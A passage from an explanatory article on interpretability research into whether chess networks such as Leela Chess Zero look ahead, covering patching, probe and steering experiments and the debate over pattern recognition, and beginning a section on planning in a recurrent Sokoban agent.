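The head's function also seems to depend on the kind of puzzle. When the opponent's reply lands on a different square from the first move, the ablation result reverses, and removing the other 4,095 weights does more harm than removing the single weight. Cruz sorted the three-move puzzles by which moves share a target square. Patching L12H12 lowered the log odds by 0.73 when the first two moves landed on one square and the third on another. When all three landed on different squares, patching any single head had no strong effect. L12H12 therefore looks like part of a mechanism for lines in which the opponent captures the piece just moved, rather than a general channel for future moves.

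### Heads that follow the moves of the pieces

A network that looks ahead also has to compute what the third move would achieve. Jenner and colleagues found attention heads whose weights resemble the legal moves of a particular piece. In a knight head, the large weights connect squares a knight's move apart. They identified 22 knight heads, 27 bishop heads and 29 rook heads by inspecting random positions, and these heads are spread fairly evenly through the layers.

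Each square's input includes 64 yes-or-no values marking which squares some piece could reach from it in one move, so the network did not have to learn this geometry from scratch.

The researchers suspected that the network uses these heads partly to work out the consequences of future moves. For example, if a rook on d4 is going to move to h4, the rook heads could pass information from h4 to the squares the rook would then attack. To test this, they took the heads for the piece that makes the third move and blocked all the information leaving that move's target square, except what goes back to the square the piece comes from. They left that connection intact so that the network could still represent the move itself. In the example, the rook heads could send information from h4 only to d4. The experiment used only puzzles with lines longer than three moves, so that there were further consequences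 to work out.

In 60% of these puzzles, the log odds of the correct move fell by at least 1.5. Blocking the same square in the heads for other pieces, or blocking a random square, had little effect.

This is good evidence for look-ahead because there is no rook on h4 before the sacrifice, so rook lines leading out of h4 matter mainly if a rook is going to arrive there. Blocking the other pieces' heads has only a small effect, which suggests that the network's computation depends on which piece will arrive. But the heads also have simpler uses, as Jenner and colleagues point out, and the blocked information could partly concern the present board, such as whether another rook already defends the square.

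### Predicting the third move with a bilinear probe

The interventions show that the third move's square holds something the network needs, but they don't show that it encodes the third move. Jenner and colleagues tested for this with a probe that takes the activations of two squares and scores how well they match:

P(t₃ = y | t₁) = softmax over y of [ U**h**(y) · V**h**(t₁) + c ]

The terms are as follows:

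- t₁ is the target square of the first move, which can be read from the network's own output.
- t₃ is the target square of the third move, which the probe has to find.
- y is a candidate for t₃, and the probe scores all 64 squares.
- **h**(y) and **h**(t₁) are the 768 activations on those two squares after a given layer.
- U and V are tables of learned weights. Each turns 768 activations into a list of 32 numbers.
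- The dot multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, which gives a high score if they match.
- c is a learned constant. If it is the same for every candidate, it has no effect on the probabilities.

Softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. Suppose each list had two numbers instead of 32, and V**h**(g6) were (2, 1). If U**h**(y) were (1.5, 1) for h4, (0.5, 0) for e5 and (0, 0) for c1, the scores would be 4, 1 and 0. With only these three candidates, h4 would get a probability of about 94%, e5 about 5% and c1 about 2%.

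The probe is called bilinear because the score is linear in each square's activations when the other square's are held fixed. It has the same form as part of the calculation that sets L12H12's attention weights, but the researchers trained U and V from scratch. A second probe of the same form, with its own weights, then uses the predicted target square to find the source square from which the piece will move.

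The researchers trained the probe on 70% of the puzzles and tested it on the rest. After layer 12, it predicted the third move's target square with 92% accuracy. The same kind of probe trained on a network with random weights reached only 15%. Guessing among 64 squares would be right less than 2% of the time, so even the random network's activations contain some useful information about the board, but most of the 92% depends on what Leela learned in training. Sandmann and colleagues applied the same filtering criteria, which left 23,601 solved puzzles, and their probes reached 90%.

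The probe's 92% accuracy in predicting Leela's next move but one applies only to puzzles with a forced line that Leela plays correctly, not to ordinary positions.

Jenner told Filan that the probe alone would have been suggestive but hard to interpret. The team tried subtracting the direction the probe had found from the activations, which often worsened the network's play, but so did random changes. They had no result in which adding such a direction made Leela choose a different move. The probe and the interventions are therefore separate experiments that point to the same squares. Nobody in this study replaced the encoded third move with another and saw the first move change to suit it.

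### The missing reply

Calculating a line of play normally means working out the opponent's reply before choosing a follow-up. Yet patching had no effect for the second move (the reply) comparable to its effect for the third (the follow-up).

In most of the puzzles, the first and second moves land on the same square, so patching that square can't distinguish between the two moves. Where they land on different squares, patching the second move's square still didn't have an unusually large effect. Jenner and colleagues also blocked the flow of information in L12H12 from the third move's square to the second's. This had an even smaller effect than blocking the flow to the first move's square.

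They suggest two explanations. The filter keeps only puzzles with an obvious reply, so the network may need little computation to find it. Or the experiment may be unable to detect the reply's role, because removing the opponent's best reply doesn't make the first move look worse. In ordinary game search, the value of a first move is

V(m₁) = min over replies r of V(m₁, r)

with V measured from the player's point of view. Suppose the opponent has two replies to a sacrifice, and the player's chances of winning are 0.90 after one and 0.97 after the other. The sacrifice is then worth 0.90. If an intervention erases the opponent's better reply, the value rises to 0.97. The experiments look for a fall in the log odds of the first move, so a network that used the reply in exactly this way could pass through them without showing it.

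The choice of altered boards may add to the problem, because an obvious recapture may well be the same move on both boards, and patching would then miss it.

The null result is therefore only weak evidence that the network ignores the reply. Still, without a positive result for the reply, the experiments show that Leela uses information tied to its own later move, but not that it works through the line move by move.

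### One line or several

The experiments also don't show how the network arrives at the third move. Jenner told Filan that the network might start from a desirable checkmate and find a first move that prepares it, or it might start from several first moves and evaluate each by its follow-ups. Only the second method would involve comparing lines.

The team tried a small test with a few puzzles in which two different first moves led to checkmate. When they intervened on one of the moves, the network still evaluated the position as winning. When they intervened on both, the evaluation dropped by more than expected from the two separate effects. This would make sense if either route were enough to support the evaluation, but the team never published the test or ran it on a large set of puzzles.

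Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) broke down the computations of BT4, a newer Leela network, into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, they report finding the look-ahead that Jenner and colleagues had described in one position, and tracing the chain of computation behind it more completely. Across a larger number of positions, they compared the 100 features that most influenced each of the network's top two moves. The overlap between the two sets averaged 7%, against 0.17% for features chosen at random.

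Lin and colleagues interpret this as parallel reasoning about candidate moves. The largely separate sets of features are compatible with internal search, but they could also arise without it. The policy head scores each move using the squares where the piece starts and lands, so one would expect different features to influence different moves even if the network never compared the lines that follow.

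### The pattern-recognition objection

A chess player who writes as p.b. argued in the discussion of Jenner's post on the forum LessWrong that all these results are consistent with the network having learned to recognise multi-move patterns.

In p.b.'s hypothetical example, the network learns that knight to g6 is often good when the black king is on h8, a queen or bishop covers g8, and a rook or queen can move to the h-file. At first it sometimes proposes the sacrifice when it doesn't work. With more training, it learns that the move fails if a black bishop on d2 can drop back to h6 and block the check, or if a black knight on g2 guards h4. By the end, the network's choice depends on whether the rook can safely use h4, so destroying the information on h4 will disrupt that choice. On this account, the patching result would look the same whether the network had calculated the line or stored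 a detailed pattern.

According to p.b., look-ahead is more general than pattern recognition. It applies an ability to predict moves and evaluate positions to any line, including combinations never seen in training, whereas patterns have to be learned case by case. In p.b.'s thought experiment, a network is trained both to choose moves and to predict forced checkmates, but one tactical theme appears only in the data for choosing moves. A network that looks ahead could still predict a checkmate involving that theme by playing through its own moves to the mate. A network that relies on patterns could not, because its training never connected the theme to a mate.

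Jenner replied that there is no clear boundary between the two. A network could learn the pattern for those exact squares only, or one that also covers the mirror image, with the king on a8. More generally, it could learn that the pawn on h7 is effectively pinned and so doesn't really protect g6, which would also apply to captures on g6 by other pieces. Further generalisations like these lead gradually to a general algorithm, and Jenner placed Leela somewhere in the middle. In the thought experiment, Jenner expected the network to generalise correctly if the missing theme was narrow, but was less sure about a broad one, such as all back-rank mates.

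The strongest support for Jenner's reply comes from the attention heads. L12H12 connects whichever squares the first and third moves use, and a single pair of tables, U and V, finds the third move across thousands of puzzles. Both results would be unlikely if each pattern had its own separate mechanism. The probe also does more than detect that h4 is available, since a rook can usually reach several squares and the probe has to pick the right one. But shared mechanisms don't rule out p.b.'s view, which is that the network has general circuits, for example for whether a piece can reach a square, and builds specialised patterns on top of them.

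Part of the disagreement is therefore about what counts as look-ahead. If the network only has to represent a future move and use it to choose the present one, a rich enough multi-move pattern could qualify. If look-ahead requires a procedure that works on unfamiliar combinations, the three lines of evidence don't show whether the network has one, because all the puzzles come from human games and none of the experiments tests unfamiliar material.

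### A test on composed problems

p.b. then tested the network on composed chess problems, which people invent rather than take from games. They are usually designed to be hard to guess, and their positions look unlike those in ordinary play. From 193,704 problems on the website of a German association for chess composition, p.b. removed those with altered rules and checked the rest with Stockfish, which left 54,424. Many of these ask for the fastest mate in a position that White is winning anyway, something Leela was never trained to find. So p.b. kept only the 1,895 with a single winning move. Of these, 1,274 were forced mates in fewer than ten of White's moves.

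The test uses the value head to check whether the policy head picks the first move because the network has found the mate. If so, the network should also predict a win. Its predicted chance of winning may stay low if it picks the move because the move looks natural.

The network found the first move in slightly more than half the problems. It solved longer mates more often than shorter ones, although people and search programs find longer mates harder. Its predicted chance of winning averaged around 40% for the mates it solved, whatever their length, and around 30% for those it missed. The prediction also closely followed the balance of material. When White was far enough behind, it fell to about zero, even when the network had chosen the winning move.

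These predictions count against the idea that the network usually solves such problems by looking ahead to the mate. The result on depth is weaker evidence because, as p.b. suggests, deeper problems may have first moves that are easier to guess. The composer of a short problem has few moves in which to surprise the solver, so the first move tends to be an unnatural one.

Jenner replied that the problems were probably too hard. The network may often get the first move right partly by luck, without calculating why it works, which would explain its low estimate of the winning chances. The original study discarded puzzles in which Little Demon 2 found the first move, to try to avoid such cases. p.b. had considered a similar filter but thought people would complain that the problems had been chosen to make networks fail.

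The two datasets therefore favor opposite conclusions about whether Leela looks ahead. In positions from human games that Leela solves confidently from start to finish, patching the third move's square lowers both the probability of the correct move and the value head's estimate of winning. In the artificial positions, where finding the first move counts as success, the value head's output often doesn't indicate that the network has found a win. Both results are consistent with a network that looks ahead in familiar tactical positions but relies on patterns when the position is too strange or the line too long.

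### Unfamiliar boards and a missed mate

Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, measured how well another chess network handles unfamiliar positions. They trained a transformer with 270 million weights to choose Stockfish's moves, using data that excluded positions where a side had more pieces of one kind than it starts with (three queens, for example) or two bishops on squares of the same colour. The network solved 54.7% of puzzles of these unseen kinds from start to finish, compared with 58.8% of ordinary puzzles.

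That is better than one would expect from a store of exact patterns, although a third queen may leave most of the familiar patterns intact. On stranger boards, with up to 15 white knights, 90% of the network's moves were legal but only 2% matched Stockfish's choice. A general look-ahead procedure should not fail so badly because of extra knights. Mészáros and colleagues tested only the behaviour of a different network, so their results show how far such networks generalise but not what computation is responsible.

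A position that Lin and colleagues examined gives a smaller but more direct example of BT4 relying on patterns. White can give mate in one by capturing a pawn on h7 with the queen. The network gave this move a probability of 28.8%, less than the 35.8% it gave to a pawn capture. When the researchers removed White's own pawn on g2, which has no part in the mate, the probability of the mating move rose to 91.7%. Switching off a single feature that marks the pawn had almost the same effect. Lin and colleagues attribute the mating move's low probability to defensive features that had too much influence on the choice. A program that reliably calculated even one move ahead would have played the mate with or without the pawn.

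### Where the two sides agree

Jenner and p.b. ended their exchange closer than their opening positions suggest. Jenner thought it quite plausible that only a small part of Leela's strength comes from look-ahead, and expected most of the network's weights to store knowledge and patterns rather than clear-cut algorithms. p.b. accepted that the results on composed problems are consistent with the network relying mostly on patterns, with look-ahead occasionally contributing. In the interview with Filan, Jenner guessed that some look-ahead always happens in the network but often makes no difference, because heuristics have already determined the move.

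They still disagreed about how to describe such a mixture. p.b. expected a turning point in training at which a network that has really learned to search can discard much of its stored knowledge, and thought Leela never reached it. Jenner agreed that Leela is probably below any such point but didn't see why there should be one. He thought the natural scale runs from a table that lists a move for every position to a search that uses no heuristics, and that Leela is far from both ends.

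Neither p.b. nor Jenner could name an experiment for which they would clearly predict different results. p.b. suggested training Leela further on helpmates, problems in which both sides cooperate to checkmate one king, since a general look-ahead procedure should adapt to them quickly while patterns learned from competitive play would help little. Jenner expected Leela to learn helpmates faster than a new network would, but mostly because of something closer to pattern recognition than to search.

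## Leela Chess Zero: longer lines, and correct moves it finds but does not play

The three pieces of evidence from Jenner and colleagues all concern the third move and come from puzzles that Leela solves. In a later study of the same network, Cruz looked for moves later than the third, and for a second line of play alongside the first. Sandmann and colleagues (first posted in 2025, revised in 2026) studied puzzles that Leela gets wrong even though one of its middle layers favours the right move.

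These failures also help show whether Leela represents the best third move or the third move it will play, because in solved puzzles the two are always the same.

### Sorting puzzles by shared squares

Cruz sorts puzzles by which moves share a target square. Each target square gets a digit, numbered in order of first use, and a puzzle's label lists the digit for each move. In the running example, the knight lands on g6 (1), the pawn captures it there (1), and the rook goes to h4 (2), so the puzzle is a 112. A line with two sacrifices in a row, each captured, followed by a final move elsewhere, is an 11223. The notation omits starting squares because splitting the 112 puzzles by starting square made no significant difference to the patching results.

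The effect of patching the last move's square depends on how the last three moves are related. In the table, each letter stands for a different square.

| Last three moves | What happens | Three-move puzzle | Five-move puzzle | Effect of patching the last square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAC | The opponent captures the piece just moved, and the player moves elsewhere | 112 | 11223 | Strong |
| ABC | All three moves land on different squares | 123 | 11234 | Moderate |
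| ACC | The player captures the piece that has just replied | 122 | 11233 | Weak |

The order is the same for the third and fifth moves, and partly for the seventh. The attention head L12H12 follows a similar rule. In 11223 puzzles, it carries information from the fifth move's square directly to the first's, and also to the third's. Cruz infers that the network reuses one mechanism wherever the pattern occurs in a line, rather than learning a separate one for each depth. Some categories break the rule. In 12334 puzzles, for example, the head should draw mainly on the fifth move's square but draws on the third's.

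Other heads have a similar role in other positions. L12H12 matters most when the line ends in checkmate, while L12H17 matters more when it doesn't, mainly in longer lines. This difference helps explain why L12H12 had a large effect in only a minority of the original puzzles. Cruz says the study can't show whether the network is planning or matching sophisticated patterns.

### The fifth move, the seventh and the opponent's replies

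Cruz concludes that Leela can process information up to seven moves ahead, the seventh being the player's own fourth move, but the evidence is much weaker for more distant moves. Patching has a clear effect in most categories for the fifth move, but only a small effect for the seventh. In the 1123456 puzzles, the probe for the seventh move does only slightly better on Leela than on a network with random weights.

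The puzzles may account for part of this weakness. There were only about 2,200 seven-move puzzles, divided among many categories, so a probe had few examples to learn from. Cruz had to relax the filter to get even that many. The weaker network could give the first move a probability of up to 20%, and Leela had to be confident only about the first three moves. If Leela would have left the annotated line at the fifth move, it may not have represented that line's seventh move at all. The results are good evidence that the network uses information about the fifth move in some positions, but very weak evidence that it uses information about the seventh.

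Probes find the squares of the opponent's moves, the second and fourth in the line, with high accuracy, usually best after layer 13. But when no other move in the line shares the opponent's square, patching that square has no significant direct effect in any category, so the information has no clear causal role. Some of it may also be easy to read from the board, since the probe on the random network does noticeably better for the first and second moves than for later ones.

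The fourth move, which is the opponent's, is harder to decode than the fifth, which is the player's. That would be surprising if the network worked through the line in order, because the fifth move depends on the fourth. The network may encode the opponent's replies in a form that the probe decodes poorly, or it may find the player's later moves without first working out those replies. Cruz favours the view that the network uses information about the opponent in some less direct way. As with the null result for the second move, patching could miss a reply that the network uses.

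### Two lines at once

To find out whether the network considers alternatives, Cruz needed puzzles in which Leela gives each of two first moves a probability of at least 30%. On both lines, Leela had to give the reply and the third move at least 70%. One line had to be the best line, and it could not end in checkmate. The two first moves and the two third moves had to land on four different squares. Of 4,062,423 Lichess puzzles, 609 qualified.

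Here 1A and 1B are the first moves of the two lines, and 3A and 3B are their follow-ups. Patching the square of 1B raises the odds of 1A, as expected, because the policy head uses that square to score 1B. More interestingly, patching the square of 3B often raises the odds of 1A too, and patching the square of 3A often raises the odds of 1B. L12H12 mostly carries information within each line, from 3A to 1A and from 3B to 1B, and carries little between the lines.

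The four categories Cruz plotted are small, with 36, 111, 49 and 71 puzzles. In half to two thirds of the puzzles, the two first moves had noticeably different probabilities.

The test shows that the network can represent two lines in the same position and that each one affects the choice of move. It doesn't show internal search, which would also require the network to evaluate the lines and choose between them on that basis. The rise in 1A's odds isn't evidence of this, because probabilities must add up to 1, so lowering only 1B's score raises the probability of every other move. Suppose 1A and 1B each have 45% and all other moves share 10%. If patching 3B halves the weight behind 1B and changes nothing else, the weights become 0.45, 0.225 and 0.10. Dividing by their sum, 0.775, gives 1A a probability of 58%, so its log odds rise by about 0.53 even though its own score is unchanged and the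 network hasn't compared the lines.

Measuring each move's score before the network turns the scores into probabilities would remove this effect. A stronger test would be to change how well line B turns out while keeping its moves the same, and check whether Leela's preference changes to match.

Lin and colleagues found a similar separation in the newer network BT4. They switched off features that supported one of the top two moves and measured how much later features changed. In positions where the network clearly preferred one move, later features supporting the same move as the switched-off features changed by 67.1% on average, and those supporting the other move changed by 1.8%. Like the small overlap between the two moves' features, this is consistent with search but could also occur without it. A search would also need a component that evaluates the position each line leads to, and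 neither study has identified one.

Cruz also built a few positions by hand in which two different first moves led to mate in two, because the Lichess puzzles contained no suitable ones. In one of them, Leela played neither first move, but L12H12 still connected mainly the squares of the two mating lines, though weakly. So the head can connect the squares of a line that the network doesn't play.

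### Reading a choice of move from every layer

Sandmann and colleagues studied such cases systematically by asking which move the network would choose if it stopped computing early. Their method extends the logit lens, a technique from research on language models. It works because each layer changes the activations by adding an update to them and rescaling the result:

**h**ₗ = Norm(α**h**ₗ₋₁ + update(**h**ₗ₋₁))

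Here **h**ₗ is the activations after step l, and α is a constant of about 2.34. Each layer takes two such steps, one for its attention heads and one for a feed-forward block, which processes each square separately. To get a move after a given layer, the researchers run the network up to that point, set all later updates to zero but keep the rescaling, and pass the result to the unchanged policy head.

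Unlike a probe, this method has no trained parts that could compute the answer on their own. Other versions of the lens have parts trained to reproduce the network's final output. Sandmann and colleagues point out that this training would tend to hide the disagreements they wanted to study.

The policy head never receives these early activations in normal use, so the researchers first checked that the resulting moves made sense. They entered each layer's policy in a tournament as a separate player. The policy read from the input alone had an Elo rating of 351. Strength rose to 993 by layer 5 and had reached only 1,082 by layer 10. It then climbed to 1,670 at layer 13, the last but one, and 2,268 for the full network. (The layers are numbered from 0 to 14.)

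The network's top move can change several times as it computes. In one puzzle, which resembles the running example, Black sacrifices a knight on g3 to prepare a rook mate on h6. The sacrifice first became the top move at layer 6, with 27%. A losing queen check led at layer 9 with 49%, and playing the rook to h6 immediately led at layer 12 with 52%. The sacrifice led again at layer 13 and finished with 88%.

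### Correct moves that disappear

In some puzzles, the network ranks the correct first move highest at an intermediate layer but not in its final output. Sandmann and colleagues call these forgotten puzzles. One has a forced mate in two that begins with a queen capture on f1. The capture had a probability of 88% at layer 12, 31% at layer 13 and 5.8% in the output, where a quiet queen move to c8 led with 37%. Sandmann and colleagues found 8,648 forgotten puzzles after applying the filters that Jenner and colleagues used for difficulty and a predictable reply. They also found forgotten puzzles in every other Leela network they examined.

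In the forgotten set, 87.3% of the winning lines involve a sacrifice. More than three quarters of the correct first moves are captures, slightly fewer are checks, and many are both. In 68.3% of cases, Leela plays a quiet move instead.

A correct move at a middle layer is not enough to show that the network found the solution by look-ahead. Early layers favour captures and checks in general, so they sometimes rank the right move first without any calculation. In one of the forgotten puzzles, the winning rook capture already ranked first after layer 0.

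Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier look-ahead experiments on the forgotten puzzles and found the same pattern. Patching the third move's square had an outsized effect in the middle and later layers. In 85.9% of the puzzles tested, the effect was larger than 95% of the effects from patching a random square. Removing only the L12H12 connection from the third move's square to the first move's square lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. The probe's accuracy on the third move reached 79%, compared with 90% for solved puzzles.

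Another experiment tested whether look-ahead had helped rank the correct move first. It used 2,068 forgotten puzzles that showed the patching effect and in which the correct move still ranked first at layer 13. Cutting the L12H12 connection removed the move from first place in 29.9% of them, while cutting the head's other 4,095 connections together did so in only 9.8%. Cutting both the L12H12 connection and the matching one in L13H3, which partly backs up L12H12, removed the move from first place in 44.4%.

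In a substantial share of these puzzles, the correct move ranked first partly because of information about the third move. In the others, that information may have travelled by another route, as Sandmann and colleagues suggest, or the move may have ranked first for simpler reasons. The evidence rules out a general breakdown of look-ahead in the forgotten puzzles, but it doesn't show that look-ahead found every solution.

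### What the value head's preference means

In 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles, the value head gives a higher chance of winning after the correct move than after the move Leela chose. Sandmann and colleagues played each move on the board and gave the network the new position, which amounts to a one-move search outside the network. The result therefore does not show that one part of the network identifies the correct move from the original position while another part fails to use it.

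In forgotten puzzles, the value head doesn't detect the win before the correct move is played. Its average estimates are 21.6% for a win, 42.1% for a draw and 36.3% for a loss, compared with a 63.0% average chance of winning in solved puzzles. After the correct move in a forgotten puzzle, the estimated chance of winning rises to 75.6%. In the puzzle that begins with a rook capture, the network initially estimated a 72% chance of losing. It estimated a 99.5% chance of winning after the capture and a 91% chance of losing after the king move it preferred.

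The 97.0% figure therefore shows that the network can usually identify the better position once that position is reached. It doesn't show that the network had already identified the win in the puzzle position. Sandmann and colleagues describe the network as internally solving the problem and then giving the wrong answer. The decodable third move supports that description better than the value head's low estimate does. Some of the winning line is present in the network and affects its choice of move, but its estimate of the result doesn't reflect a win.

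### The shift towards safe play

To find out what replaces the correct move, Sandmann and colleagues measured which features of a position each layer's chosen moves tend to improve. They used scores from Stockfish 8, as McGrath and colleagues had done with AlphaZero, but applied them to moves instead of activations. A layer's preference for a concept is

preference = Σ (probability of the move) × (change in the concept's score)

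with the sum taken over all legal moves. Suppose a quiet move raises the player's king safety by 20 points and a sacrifice lowers it by 40. A layer that gives them 75% and 25% has a preference of 15 − 10 = 5. One that gives them 95% and 5% has a preference of 19 − 2 = 17.

Early and middle layers favour moves that create threats and expose the enemy king, while later layers increasingly favour moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats. This shift fits how late the network drops correct moves. In 63.4% of the forgotten puzzles, the correct move still ranks first after the last layer's attention heads, so only the final feed-forward block can have displaced it.

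The researchers then used 10,000 positions from ordinary computer games to find the direction in the activations that most increases Leela's preference for reducing the opponent's threats. They pushed the activations on all 64 squares the opposite way at layer 13, with a strength chosen on a separate collection of puzzles. This recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. Pushing in random directions helped much less.

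A single change of direction can restore most of the lost solutions, but this doesn't identify what removed them. Puzzles reward aggressive play, so almost any push towards forcing moves should help at least somewhat. In a general collection of 10,000 puzzles, Leela with the same steering also solved 34.4% of those whose solution no layer had originally found, so the steering does more than undo a late override. It gained 519 puzzles overall and lost 129 that Leela had solved before.

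Sandmann and colleagues tested the simpler explanation that their concepts merely stand for captures, checks and sacrifices. Concepts that distinguish these moves better tend to steer better, but three of the four safety concepts, including the opponent's threats, worked better than this relationship predicts. In another test, they steered at layer 2 and followed the effect through the network. In the forgotten puzzles that this recovered, about three quarters of the correct move's gain in log odds came in the last layer. Both results support a late preference for safety, although the researchers can't yet say how the network implements it.

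The preference is usually useful. On the puzzles Leela solves, the policy read from layer 13 picks the correct first move only 76.7% of the time, so the last layer corrects many more mistakes on these puzzles than it could introduce. The training target did not favor the safe move in the forgotten puzzles. When the researchers ran Leela's training search on them, an average of 93.1% of its visits went to the correct move. They suggest that a preference suited to ordinary positions carries over to rare ones where it fails.

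### A best line, a conditional move and a forecast

The forgotten puzzles separate things that coincide in solved ones. A best line is a fact about the position: the moves that both sides should play, whoever is playing. A conditional move is what a particular network would choose if the game reached a later position. A forecast is about what will actually happen from here, so it also depends on whether the game will reach that position. In probabilities,

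P(third move happens) = P(m₁ | s) × P(m₂ | s₁) × P(m₃ | s₂)

where s is the present position, s₁ the position after the first move, and s₂ the position after the reply. The conditional move depends only on the last factor.

Leela gives a probability of 5.8% to the queen capture on f1 that begins the mate. If the reply has a probability of 90% and Leela would then give the mating move 80%, the mating move has about a 4% chance of being played when Leela picks moves at random according to their probabilities. The chance is zero if Leela always plays its top move, as it does in these puzzle tests.

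In his interview with Filan, Jenner described look-ahead as the network "representing which moves it's likely going to make". That is a forecast, which fits the puzzles in his study, where Leela goes on to play the line, but not the forgotten puzzles. In those, the decodable third move belongs to a line that Leela won't enter, so it is a move Leela would play if it reached that position rather than a forecast.

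This reading depends on how Sandmann and colleagues selected the puzzles. They kept a puzzle only if Leela gave more than 50% probability to each of the player's later moves, given the correct moves before it. A move with more than half the probability must be the top choice, so in all 8,648 puzzles Leela would play the third move after the sacrifice and the expected reply. Without this filter, a probe might recover the best third move even if Leela would never play it, in which case the move wouldn't be conditional behaviour either.

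The probe is also conditional, since it starts from the target square of a given first move. Leela chose a different first move in the forgotten puzzles, so the researchers had to supply the square of the correct one. The probe therefore recovers what would follow if the player made the sacrifice. Neither study reports whether the follow-up to the quiet move Leela prefers can also be decoded, so the network might still contain a forecast somewhere else.

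The middle layers may still forecast the network's moves, with the last layers then making the forecast false. This interpretation is less natural for positions with two lines, where both third moves affect the output although at most one of them can happen. A forecast could still weight each line by its probability, but then the signal for the third move should weaken as the first move becomes less likely. Patching effects and probe accuracy are lower in forgotten puzzles than in solved ones, but this may have nothing to do with forecasting. The first move starts with a lower probability in forgotten puzzles, so patching can reduce it less, and probes on a random network also do worse on these puzzles.

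The quality of the forecast also depends on which system it is about, since the same third move would be a poor forecast for the policy network and a good one for the complete engine. With external search switched on, the engine plays the correct first move in 53.7% of the forgotten puzzles when it can examine up to eight positions, and in 97.8% when it can examine up to 800. The best line and the conditional move are the same with or without search.

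Leela's value head is trained to predict results, so its estimate could reflect the moves Leela will go on to play. Sandmann and colleagues compared its estimate for a position with the average of its estimates after each legal move, weighted by the probability the policy head gives that move. For forgotten puzzles, the direct estimate of winning is 21.6% and the weighted average is 23.0%, so the value head's estimate agrees with the moves Leela is inclined to play. But the two heads share nearly all of the network, so they may both miss the same tactic without the value head representing what the policy head will choose.

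The forgotten puzzles still don't show whether the network represents the third move as the best one or as the move it would play itself after the first move and reply, because the selection rule ensures that these are the same move. To tell the two apart, researchers would need positions where Leela would play an inferior third move after the correct first move and reply. They could then check whether the inferior move or the best one can be decoded at the starting position. The filters in all three studies exclude such positions.

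## Sokoban: reading a plan out of a recurrent agent

Experiments on Sokoban go further than the chess experiments on two points. The chess experiments couldn't separate the best later move from the one Leela would play, and none of them replaced an encoded later move with a different one to see whether the first move changed to suit it.

### Why the puzzle rewards planning

In Sokoban, a player walks around a grid of floor and walls and pushes boxes onto targets. The levels in these studies have four boxes and four targets on an 8 × 8 grid. At each step the player moves one square up, down, left or right, or stays put. Walking into a box pushes it one square if the square beyond is free. The player can't pull boxes.

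Many mistakes are therefore permanent. A box in a corner can never come out, and a box at the entrance to a corridor can block the player from everything behind it. The level is then lost, although the episode may continue for another hundred steps.

The scoring makes some of these mistakes tempting. A box that reaches a target earns 1 point, a box that leaves one costs 1, each step costs 0.01, and finishing the level earns 10. Training discounts later rewards by 3% per step, so 10 points that arrive in 50 steps are now worth

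10 × 0.97⁵⁰ ≈ 2.2

Suppose pushing a box onto a target would block a corridor that the agent needs. The agent would gain 1 point immediately but forfeit a bonus worth 2.2 and the points for any box stuck behind the blockage. An agent that responds only to the nearest reward will make the push.

### An agent trained without search

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained a network on this puzzle using nothing but rewards. After each action, training changes the weights in proportion to

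(g − v) × gradient of log π(a)

Here g is the discounted reward that followed, v is the value head's prediction of it, and π(a) is the probability that the policy gave to the action taken. Training makes that action more likely in similar situations if g exceeds v and less likely if g falls short. The method is "model-free", meaning no separate program or network predicts what a push will do. Unlike AlphaZero and Leela, this agent had no search to copy, so any look-ahead inside it came from trial and error.

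The network is recurrent: it has a memory that carries over from one action to the next. It consists of three layers, and the signal passes through all three at each tick. The main version makes three ticks before every action:

s′ = F(F(F(s, x), x), x)

where s is the memory left by the previous action, x is the current board, and F is one tick. The third layer's output feeds into the first layer at the next tick, so information can pass through nine layers in sequence before the agent acts.

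Each layer's memory, its cell state, has 32 numbers for every square of the board. At each tick, every number c changes to

c′ = f·c + i·u

Here u is a new value that the layer computes, largely from the square and its neighbours. The network also computes f and i, which lie between 0 and 1. When f is 1 and i is 0, the number stays the same. A partly built plan can therefore carry over from one action to the next, whereas Leela computes everything afresh for each position.

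### Behaviour that looks like planning

Guez and colleagues defined planning by its effects rather than its mechanism. They asked whether a definition should exclude a network that had learned to imitate a planner almost perfectly. They chose to test for three abilities a planner should have: handling unfamiliar situations, learning from little data, and making good use of extra time.

After a billion steps of training, the agent solved 99% of levels it had not seen. That result alone is weak evidence of planning, because a feedforward network with no memory and about 26 times as many weights solved 96%. The other tests are more informative. The agent trained only on levels with four boxes, but its success rate fell by just 3.5 percentage points on levels with seven. A smaller version with one layer and one tick lost 18.5 points. When both trained on only 10,000 levels, the full agent did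 6.5 points worse on new levels than on familiar ones, and the smaller version did 33.5 points worse.

To test whether extra time helped, the researchers forced trained agents to stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level. The board didn't change, so the agents got more ticks of computation but no new information. They then solved about 5% more levels of medium difficulty. A simpler recurrent network, whose memory wasn't laid out like the board, didn't improve.

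An agent that works out a plan over many ticks would behave like this, but so might one that needs several ticks just to combine information from distant parts of the board before applying a rule of thumb. *Pacing Outside the Box*, a report on a replication of the agent, adds that it often paces around before attempting a level, but acts straight away if it is given time to think first. We can't tell from its behaviour what it does with that time.

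### Two labels for every square

Bush and colleagues therefore looked inside an agent of this kind, which they had trained for 250 million steps and which solved 97.3% of new levels. They reasoned that a plan in Sokoban might take the form of a map, since what happens on a square depends mostly on the squares next to it. They gave each square two labels:

- The agent label records whether the agent will enter the square again before the episode ends and, if so, from which direction it will enter next time.
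- The box label records whether a box will be pushed off the square again and, if so, in which direction the next one will go.

Each label has five possible values: four directions and "never".

Take a corridor of four squares in a row, with the agent on the first, a box on the second and a target on the fourth. The agent will push the box right twice and the level will end. At the start, the labels are:

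| Square | Agent's next entry | Next push of a box off the square |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (agent) | Never | Never |
| 2 (box) | From the left | Right |
| 3 (empty) | From the left | Right |
| 4 (target) | Never | Never |

After the first push, the agent stands on square 2, and both labels there change to "never". The two labels on square 3 describe the same event, since a box leaves a square when the agent steps onto it.

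To fill in the labels, the researchers have to let the agent play the level to the end and then work backwards. In the AlphaZero study, a concept such as a mate threat was a function of the position alone. Bush and colleagues define a label as

label = C(board, square, earlier boards, weights)

If the weights change, the agent may take another route on the same board, which would change the labels. The labels therefore describe what this particular agent will do, including its mistakes. A representation of a good solution could still predict them well, because the agent usually solves the level.

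### What the probes recovered

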